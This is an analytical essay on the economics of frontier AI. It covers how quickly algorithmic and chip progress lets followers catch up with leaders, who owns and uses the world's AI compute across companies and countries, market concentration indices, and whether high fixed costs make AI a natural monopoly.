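A single yearly rate also doesn't show who benefits. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes gave about an eightfold gain, and including published estimates for improvements the team did not test raised the total to about 76-fold.

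The paper attributes most of the missing gain to changes that help large training runs more than small ones. The most important was the move from the LSTM, a type of network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which processes many tokens in parallel and underlies today's language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly poor loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one.

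Extending those curves to the size of a large run in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,400-fold since 2012. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so their curves had to be extrapolated by five orders of magnitude, which is a weak point. Still, other work on small runs also finds slow progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and found that efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found a factor of 1.6 a year in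 a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible on fixed data.

Part of the progress measured at the frontier may therefore come from leaders training ever larger models with methods that everyone knows. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency appears to improve by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A follower that never trains larger models would see little of that improvement.

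How much a better method saves depends on the result the follower wants to match. The Transformer, for example, saved more at the lower loss. This favours leaders less than it first appears. Once a well-funded company or state learns the method, it can get most of the saving if it can afford training runs near the size of the leader's older ones, which a university laboratory cannot.

### Two effects, one leader

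Pilz and colleagues combine the two steps of their formula p = f_a(f_h(i)), from investment i to performance p, into one function, f_c(i). They assume that it rises over time for every level of investment:

f_c(i) next year > f_c(i) this year

As costs fall, the whole curve of performance against investment shifts. Pilz and colleagues describe this shift in terms of an *access effect*, the fall in the money needed to reach a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, the rise in the performance a given sum buys. Because both effects come from the same shift, a leader cannot benefit from the performance effect without its followers benefiting from the access effect.

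Their example has three developers with constant budgets: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none can train a model with "Capability X". As costs fall, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and finally the individual. By the time the company has Capability X, the large investor has used the same fall in costs to move well beyond it. The order never changes because more investment always buys more performance, and a given investment buys the same performance for all three.

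For a while, only the large investor has Capability X, which Pilz and colleagues note can amount to a temporary monopoly. In practice, large investors also raise their budgets faster than others, which widens the performance gap but does not raise the cost of Capability X for the company or the individual.

Once performance reaches a ceiling beyond which improvements are no longer useful, the performance effect stops helping the leader, while the access effect keeps bringing followers closer. This ceiling can come from the application as well as from technical limits. For example, a voice-controlled device that understands a fixed list of commands gains nothing from a model that is better at recognising rare words. On such tasks, followers eventually catch up with the leader, which is consistent with Fogelson and colleagues' proof that bounded measures converge.

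### How long a follower has to wait

The model gives the order in which developers arrive but no dates. For those, suppose that effective compute determines capability. The leader has effective compute C today, the follower has C/R, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. The follower reaches the leader's present position after t years, when

(C/R)·G^t = C

Dividing by C/R gives G^t = R, so t = ln(R)/ln(G), and

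months behind = 12 · ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

*Meek Models* assumes annual growth factors of 1.4 for chips, 2.8 for methods and 3.57 for investment, based mostly on the period from 2010 to 2023. If the follower's investment grows as fast as the leader's, its effective compute grows by 1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57, or about 14-fold a year. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is then 12 · ln(16)/ln(14), or about 12.6, months behind. With a hundredth of the leader's compute, it is 20.9 months behind, so a compute gap more than six times as large makes the delay only two thirds longer.

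A follower with a fixed budget gains only from better chips and methods, so its effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8). At that rate, it needs about two years to reach the leader's starting point from 16-fold behind and 3.4 years from 100-fold behind. An individual with $10,000 would need 8.4 years to match what a company can do today with $1 billion.

Meanwhile, the leader's effective compute keeps growing. At 14-fold a year, it increases nearly 200-fold in two years. A follower with a fixed budget that started 16-fold behind would need about four years from today to match a capability the leader first achieves a year from now. The follower doesn't get there first, but it still reaches every level of capability the leader has passed.

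The rate of progress in methods is the most uncertain input, so the table below varies it and holds the other two rates at their historical values. Waits are in months, and "growing" means that the follower's budget grows as fast as the leader's.

| Yearly gain from methods | 16-fold gap, growing budget | 16-fold gap, fixed budget | 100-fold gap, growing budget | 100-fold gap, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
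| 1.6-fold (small runs) | 16 | 41 | 27 | 69 |
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 13 | 24 | 21 | 40 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 9 | 13 | 14 | 21 |
| 50-fold (top of Epoch AI's range) | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

The first row suits a small developer better than a large one, because methods improve more slowly for small runs. The uncertainty about chip prices matters much less. With methods improving 2.8-fold, the fixed-budget follower with a 16-fold gap waits between 22 and 25 months across Epoch AI's whole confidence interval for those prices.

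Spending has recently grown at about the assumed rate. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Both rates may fall, because leading developers have been taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. Once they hold most of it, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on how fast the total supply grows. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If leader and follower both slowed to that pace, effective compute would grow sevenfold a year and a 16-fold gap would mean a lag of 17 months.

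Another limit is the length of training runs, which has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs would stop making economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer and developers did not use additional chips to compensate, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, and the lag for a follower with one-sixteenth of the leader's compute would rise to 14 months. A slowdown that affects everyone lengthens the lag even if the leader's advantage in compute stays the same, because the leader itself would take longer to increase its effective compute 16-fold.

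Capability growth can also speed up. Using data through the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A follower ten points behind would have needed over 14 months to gain those ten points at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

### Unequal access to new methods and cheap chips

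Pilz and colleagues doubt the assumption used so far, that a follower benefits from every improvement as soon as the leader does. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think the methods of frontier developers now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.

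Secrecy has a limited effect in the formula because secret methods multiply the compute ratio, while the lag depends on the ratio's logarithm. If secret methods make the leader three times as efficient, a 16-fold gap in physical compute becomes a 48-fold gap in effective compute. At 14-fold annual growth, that adds five months to the lag, whatever the size of the original gap.

The follower may also get new methods late rather than never. If each one arrives a year late, the follower's efficiency stays 2.8 times lower than the leader's, which adds 4.7 months to its lag. If methods improve 10-fold a year instead, a one-year delay adds about seven months. Faster progress makes secrecy more valuable, but it also shortens the wait the follower would face without secrecy. The total lag for a 16-fold gap would be nearly 16 months, compared with 17 at the slower rate.

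Data may be easier to withhold than methods. In Patel and Han's experiment, better datasets improved efficiency 12-fold over six years, while better models improved it only 3.7-fold. Those datasets were public, but leading developers' data-related costs now run to billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI. A follower can reinvent a training method from a hint, but it would have to pay for its own data. Patel and Han caution that selecting data carefully may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both poor and good text.

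Chip prices also differ between buyers. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as much peak speed per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. The comparison overstates Google's advantage because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Taken at face value, the advantage would put Google about four months ahead of a follower that has to buy from Nvidia.

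The difference was larger for buyers of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In early 2025 it delivered less than a fifth as much peak speed per dollar as Nvidia's GB200, a gap that would add seven to eight months to a buyer's lag. Peak speed understates the H20's value for running models, where memory matters more.

### What a leader's spending cannot do

In the formula, the leader's spending after it reaches a capability does not affect when a follower reaches it too. That depends on how far behind the follower was when the leader got there and how fast the follower's own effective compute grows. The leader can widen the gap by spending more beforehand, but each doubling of the gap delays a fixed-budget follower by only six months. If the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year, delaying it by ten years would require the leader to have about 860,000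 times the follower's compute, the ratio of $1 billion to about $1,200.

A leader therefore cannot keep a rival from reaching a fixed capability through spending alone, as long as the rival benefits from falling costs. Either better methods or cheaper chips would be enough. With a fixed budget and a 16-fold gap, the rival would reach that capability in 2.7 years through better methods alone, or in 8.2 years through cheaper chips alone. Its budget would have to shrink by about three quarters every year to cancel out both.

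The conclusion fails only if the rival's effective compute stops growing before the rival reaches the capability. That could happen to everyone at once if chips stopped improving and researchers ran out of better methods. Gundlach and colleagues connect the two, arguing that a limit on the size of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress, because the best methods may show their value only in large runs and be overlooked in small ones.

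It could also happen to the rival alone, if the rival could neither buy cheaper chips nor learn or invent better methods, and nobody gave it more money. Rising chip costs can work against a follower. Monthly rents for H200s rose 2.6-fold between January and October 2026, so a developer renting them would have got about 62 per cent less computation for its money. Methods that improve 2.8-fold a year would have made that computation only about 2.2 times as effective over those nine months, too little to offset the higher rents. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold a year, better methods would have more than offset them. Even at the slower rate, rents would have to keep rising at that pace to hold the developer back for good. A leader that wanted to bring this about would have to control the supply of chips or the terms on which others can get them, which takes more than a large training budget.

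## Who holds the world's AI compute

A company or state can set the terms on which others get chips only if it holds or can command a large share of them. A company's share depends on whether one counts the chips it owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, but agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site to Anthropic. A country's share depends on whether one counts the chips on its territory or those its firms control anywhere. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

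### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Analysts call them hyperscalers because of the size of their data-centre fleets. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, or five million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers had sold by then. Epoch AI attributes this to Google's own TPU chips. Meta had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

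For these figures, Epoch AI starts from the chip designers' accounts to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sold, then assigns the chips to buyers. It assigns Google's and Amazon's chips to the companies themselves, and Huawei's to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total, are harder to assign. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides the revenue using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what the buyers spend on equipment and buildings. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for 13, Amazon and Google for 9 each, and Oracle for 7 to 8.

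These estimates involve a lot of judgement. Analysts had put Meta's share at 11 per cent in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending, even though that spending grew rapidly that year, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the figure to 13 per cent. The figures for Amazon and Google are less certain because both companies also build their own chips, so it is hard to infer from their capital spending how much they buy from Nvidia. Oracle's figure for 2024 depends on a single research firm.

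Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also does not define ownership in strict legal terms. It counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that supplies them, and it assigns some data centres to one company even though outside investors co-own them. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so some of the 20 million were not yet running. The dataset excludes chips smuggled into China.

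The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. Nvidia reported that its other customers led the growth in its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026.

### Users

The developers that use the most compute are a different set of companies. In September 2026, Epoch AI published these estimates for the end of 2025. The last column compares each median with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running then.

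| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 per cent interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

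The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the 16 million running. That agrees with Epoch AI's earlier conclusion that these five developers probably use less than half of the total. The 16 million figure assumes that chips take three months to go from sale to operation. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the five developers used just over half. The estimates also omit chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add another 5 percentage points.

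OpenAI's figure is among the best supported, because the company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia models, and got a broadly similar result from OpenAI's reported $16 billion bill for cloud computing. For Anthropic, it had to rely partly on an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) warns that the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are especially uncertain. Both labs share their parent company's chips with other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, and neither parent publishes the split. Google has said only that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

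Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but it is unclear whether Google's own frontier lab had more than OpenAI. Compute outside the five labs serves smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, scientific work and other uses. A developer that wanted to keep others from renting this compute would have to outbid all those users.

### Countries

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. The estimates, last updated in November 2026, combine customs records with data on domestic production. The American share rose from 60 to 63 per cent a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter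 that summarises the same data. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, but a smaller share of the compute because its chips were weaker.

Customs records are an unreliable basis for estimating China's share. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The same servers could therefore count as Malaysian or Chinese depending on which country's records one uses. Counting known data centres is also unreliable because China discloses little about them. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat such counts as lower bounds for China.

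Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is roughly a third of all the compute there, which implies a total of about two million. Aqib Zakaria reached a higher total of about 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by adding up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or could use remotely in other countries.

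In a second article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino made a separate estimate based on demand for AI and also got 2.8 million. He estimated that China's AI services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, allowed for idle time, and added 128,000 for training, which made about 560,000. He then assumed that only a fifth of the country's chips are in use at any moment. The agreement between the two articles is limited support for the figure, because Corvino's total depends heavily on that last assumption. He gives 10 to 30 per cent as the plausible range, which produces totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

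Some chips are hard to assign to any one country's total. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so that stockpile equals nearly a third of the compute that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025. Mainland developers cannot install the chips until Beijing allows their import.

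Counting compute by the nationality of the firms that own it gives a different distribution. American firms owned at least 74 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting the five hyperscalers, which are all American, and SpaceX, which adds about three percentage points. Some of this compute is abroad. Chinese firms also rent chips that others own. 80,000 Hours reports that Tencent has a deal with Oracle, and that most of the compute Chinese firms rent is in Southeast Asia. Tencent therefore uses chips that an American company owns and that may be in a third country.

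Neither the location of an AI supply chain activity nor the nationality of the company behind it establishes government control, as Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* after comparing the two across 47 countries and territories. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through activities on its territory. A host government can inspect a building or cut off its electricity, while the owner's home government can give the company orders. Each needs legal authority to act, and the two may disagree. The United States is in an unusually strong position because most of the compute is on its territory and belongs to its companies.

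### Seven, ten or sixteen to one

Published estimates of the American lead over China in AI compute vary between about 7 to 1 and 16 to 1, mostly because they compare different things. The lowest ratio comes from Epoch AI's shares of 72 per cent for the United States and 10 per cent for China, which cover all the compute that reached each country over four and a half years. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the lead at 10 to 1, and also compares national stocks, weighted by each processor's effectiveness.

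Smuggled chips alone could account for that difference. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so the yearly shares imply that about 69 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year, or nearly 14 million, went to the United States. China has two million, which makes the ratio 7 to 1. Without the smuggled chips, China has about 1.3 million and the ratio is a little over 10 to 1. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million would lower the ratio to about 5 to 1, but it includes chips rented abroad and may describe a later date.

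80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, writes that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, attributes the same number to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and describes it as an advantage in *training* compute. If so, the ratio compares how much compute developers use to train their models and shouldn't be used to compare the two countries' total stocks of chips.

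Gaps between individual developers can be wider or narrower than the national one. Anthropic, for example, spent more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. OpenAI alone used almost as much compute as Epoch AI's figures imply for the whole of China. A Chinese developer with a sixteenth of OpenAI's compute would have had about 109,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the Chinese total. That seems plausible for a start-up but low for a company the size of Alibaba or ByteDance, so 16 to 1 may overstate the gap between the leader and its best-equipped Chinese rival.

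The ratio for chip production is much higher. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites estimates by the Institute for Progress that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1. The US figure includes chips that US companies design and TSMC makes in Taiwan. China's stock of compute is larger than its output would suggest because most of it comes from foreign chips, which export controls have limited but not stopped.

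Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the American hyperscalers will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure and other capital goods in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. That ratio, 7.5 to 1, is close to the lowest estimate of the compute gap. The gap in compute should grow faster than the gap in spending if Chinese buyers keep getting less compute for their money.

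All the ratios in H100-equivalents are based on peak speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an Epoch AI index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide half of the world's peak compute but about 73 per cent of its capacity for running AI agents. American rules keep the best of these chips from Chinese buyers, so the American lead in running agents is probably larger than the lead in peak compute. However, the index estimates potential output, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, one of the Blackwell chips achieved about half the predicted output.

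The choice of ratio affects a rival's lag less than the range suggests, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a 16-to-1 lead puts a rival only about four months further behind than a 7-to-1 lead does.

### How concentrated the shares are

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares:

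HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal owners score 1,000. The US competition agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Google's 25 per cent share adds 625 points to the ownership index, and Meta's 11.5 per cent adds 132. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle hold the other 34.5 percentage points of the hyperscalers' share. Together they add between about 400 and 715 points, provided none has a larger share than Google. All other owners together add fewer than 90 points if none is larger than SpaceX, which has about 3 per cent. The index is therefore between about 1,150 and 1,560, below the threshold.

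The result is very different at other points in the chain.

| What the shares measure | Approximate index |
|---|---|
| Use by the five leading developers, as shares of running compute | 330, plus a contribution from all other users |
| Ownership by company | 1,150–1,560 |
| Location by country | 5,300–5,600 |
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | Close to 10,000 |

The last row reflects TSMC's near-monopoly, which makes the global supply of AI hardware fragile, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A low score for ownership offers little protection if every owner depends on the same manufacturer.

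The index is also calculated as if the owners were independent. If the five hyperscalers acted together, or one government directed them all, they would count as a single owner with 71 per cent and the index would exceed 5,000. The index also includes capacity that is already reserved, which a developer looking for chips can't use. Amazon says it won't be able to meet its customers' demand in 2026 or 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. Even so, the ownership figures suggest that one company would struggle to exclude its competitors alone. A developer that Google turned away could still approach the owners of the other three quarters of the compute. A Chinese developer would have far fewer alternatives if the US government cut it off from American firms' chips.

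### Limits on further concentration

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent of running compute at the end of 2025, and their share has been growing. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers that start with 20 per cent and grow their compute a third faster than the world's have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Once they could gain no more share, they could keep quadrupling their compute every year only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

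The Institute for Progress reports that orders in 2026 far exceed the capacity for advanced processors, the fast memory that AI chips need, and the packaging that joins the two. Some customers have offered twice the normal price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the same shortages. Shortages slow the leaders' growth but don't necessarily reduce their share of compute, since scarce chips tend to go to the buyers with the most money or the earliest orders.

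Electricity limits how quickly those buyers can put chips to work. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that the time it takes to get a site running matters more than the price of power or the tax rate. In their example of a 100-megawatt American data centre, a one-year delay costs more than $500 million over the site's life, or over 5 per cent of its value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost about 60 per cent as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers about a third as much. Land and labour costs have little effect because most of the investment goes into computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere.

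In this model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the most attractive places to build data centres, and Germany is the least. One extra year of waiting for permits and grid connections would drop the United States to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If India shortened its timelines by a year, it would rise from fifth to second. The rankings are based on the returns of an illustrative site, and the paper uses them to argue for a coalition of democracies that would build data centres together. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also warned that American permitting rules could hold back the energy supply for large data centres while non-democratic countries with capital and spare power built their own.

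Most countries are far behind in AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than a single Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, that site had around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China has been adding power for data centres quickly, so its constraint is mainly chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world.

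Delays in the United States would probably spread compute across more countries but not more companies. An American hyperscaler that cannot get power in Virginia can build in Finland or the Emirates and still own the chips. The US government would keep its authority over the company but would need the host country's cooperation to inspect the site, and the host could cut off the power. Building abroad can also carry a risk of war. In the Carnegie model, an 18-month delay from a conflict in the Middle East would push the Emirates down to fourth place.

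## Whether high fixed costs leave room for only one developer

A leader would not need to control chips if competition left its rivals unable to pay for them. That could happen if advanced AI is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. Rivals would then stop developing frontier AI because they could not recover their costs, even if nobody tried to exclude them.

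### What makes a monopoly natural

Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which one firm can supply a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms divide that quantity into Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

and the same holds for any larger number of firms. Economists call such a cost function subadditive. The simplest example is a product with a fixed cost F, which a firm pays once, and a cost c for each unit. One firm supplies the market for F + cQ and two firms for 2F + cQ, so the second firm adds F and saves nothing.

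*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants to show how high fixed costs can leave room for only one firm. If someone built a second factory, the two would undercut each other until the price only just covered the cost of making one more ball, and neither would recover the cost of its factory. The argument fails if the first factory is full and customers still want more balls, because a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could.

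A trained AI model has no such capacity limit. Its developer can serve more users without repeating the training, by copying the parameters onto more chips at almost no cost beyond the chips themselves. One large developer needs roughly as many chips as two small ones with the same total number of users. If users regard two models as identical, the second developer's research and training only duplicate the first's.

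On the strict definition, then, identical AI models are a natural monopoly however large the market gets. But several developers may still survive, because real models differ and a large market may let each developer cover its own fixed costs. Goldstein and Salib make a stronger argument when they say that fixed costs matter only in proportion to demand.

### The case for concentration

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that foundation models tend toward natural monopoly. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors. It had cost more than $100 million to train, but each answer cost very little, so the average cost fell with every additional user (economies of scale). The same model could also plan a holiday and find errors in computer code, so a developer that had paid for a model to serve one industry could enter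 others cheaply (economies of scope).

The first developers had also secured scarce inputs. Large technology companies held private data that newcomers could not get, and chips were in short supply. Newcomers often had to hire staff away from the leaders and pay them extra to join a weaker laboratory. Vipra and Korinek expected a few developers to dominate the most capable models. They expected strong competition behind the frontier, where a developer can manage with older chips and less specialised staff.

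A year later the market looked very different. Korinek and Vipra's revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), counts 16 laboratories whose models ranked above the original GPT-4 in users' votes. OpenAI's best model was still first, but the scores implied that users would prefer it to Google's only 55 per cent of the time. xAI, founded in March 2023, had reached third place within 17 months. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-4's output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months.

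Korinek and Vipra still worried that the market would "tip" towards one or a few firms. Many digital platforms went through years of competition and heavy losses before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Each generation of frontier models costs more than the last, so a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra suggest that developers made three deals in 2024 partly because they recognized this. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI.

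But the size of the market changes. Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether the cost of competing or the expected profits would grow faster.

### Market size against fixed cost

A simple model shows why that comparison matters. Suppose customers spend S a year on AI and n equal developers share the revenue. After the cost of serving users, a share m of the revenue is left. Each developer also pays F a year for research and training, so its profit is

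profit = m·S/n − F

Under free entry, developers join the market as long as they can break even, so the number that survives is m·S/F, rounded down. If total revenue S is $100 billion, the share m left after serving users is one half, and each developer has a fixed cost F of $10 billion, the market supports five developers.

If revenue and fixed cost both grow fourfold in a year, each developer has to spend $40 billion instead of $10 billion, but the market still supports five. A steep rise in the fixed cost of frontier AI reduces the number of developers only if revenue minus the cost of serving users grows more slowly than fixed cost.

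The model overestimates newcomers' profits because it assumes that they don't affect prices. In Antoine Cournot's model of competition, firms decide how much to sell and the price adjusts. If customers spend a fixed total S, each of n equal firms keeps a margin of 1/n, so its profit is S/n² − F and the market supports at most √(S/F) firms. With the same figures as before, the market supports only three. If fixed costs stayed the same, the market would have to quadruple to support twice as many.

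| Yearly growth | Developers after two years, if margins stay at half | Developers after two years, if margins fall with entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 |
| Revenue and fixed cost both fourfold | 5 | 3 |
| Revenue threefold, fixed cost fourfold | 2 | 2 |
| Revenue fourfold, fixed cost threefold | 8 | 4 |

Price competition can be harsher still. In Joseph Bertrand's model, firms with identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of serving one more user, as in the ping-pong example. Two developers would then each lose F, so only one could survive, however large the market. Korinek and Vipra described competition in 2024 as close to Bertrand's model. If they were right, the number of developers at the time was weak evidence against natural monopoly, because investors may have been covering developers' losses in the hope of backing the eventual survivor.

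### When a larger market raises the cost of competing

The model also treats the fixed cost as set by technology. In practice, developers choose how much to spend on research and training, and they spend more when there is more revenue to win. The economist John Sutton examined the consequences in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market.

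Sutton calls a sunk cost *exogenous* if the technology fixes it, like the cost of the smallest efficient factory. As the market grows, more firms can cover that cost. A sunk cost is *endogenous* if firms choose how much to spend, as they do on advertising or research that makes customers prefer their product. A larger market then makes it worthwhile for each firm to spend more, which can use up the revenue that would otherwise have supported new firms. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries and found that large markets could have many small firms if firms advertised little, but that a few firms kept large shares of even the biggest markets if they advertised heavily.

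A contest for customers shows how this works, although Sutton's own models are more general. Suppose developers compete for M, the revenue left after the cost of serving users, and developer i wins the share

s_i = F_i^β / (F₁^β + … + F_n^β)

where F_i is its spending on quality. The exponent β measures how strongly customers respond to that spending. If one developer doubles its spending, its sales grow by a factor of 2^β relative to each rival's. When every developer picks the spending that maximises its own profit, M·s_i − F_i, each of them spends

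F = β·M·(n − 1)/n²

Nobody makes a loss as long as F is no more than M/n. If β is greater than 1, this requires

n ≤ β/(β − 1)

In this formula, the limit on the number of developers does not depend on the size of the market, because a market four times as large makes each developer spend four times as much. If a developer's relative sales rise by a factor of 2.4 when it doubles its spending (β = 1.25), the market supports at most five developers. The limit is three if relative sales rise by a factor of 2.8 (β = 1.5) and two if they rise by a factor of four (β = 2). If β is 1 or less, competition on quality sets no such limit, and a growing market can support more developers.

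Nobody has measured β for AI. Scaling laws suggest that quality rises slowly with spending. But a small difference in quality may win many customers if they want the longest tasks done reliably, and few if last year's model is good enough for them.

Sutton later added that many firms can survive in research-intensive industries if customers have different needs and research for one group does little for the others. AI only partly meets this condition. Users' needs differ, but economies of scope mean that spending on one general model improves the product for nearly everyone.

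Only part of a developer's spending is sunk. It can't recover the cost of a failed training run, but it can often find someone else to use its chips. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, recovers some of its costs by renting its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Entering is less risky for a newcomer that can rent out its chips if its models fail.

### What developers earn and spend

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its revenue has recently grown much faster than this spending. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), an article on the company's filing to go public, reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure expenses rose a little over fourfold,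 to almost $19 billion, so they fell from about 170 per cent of revenue to 57 per cent.

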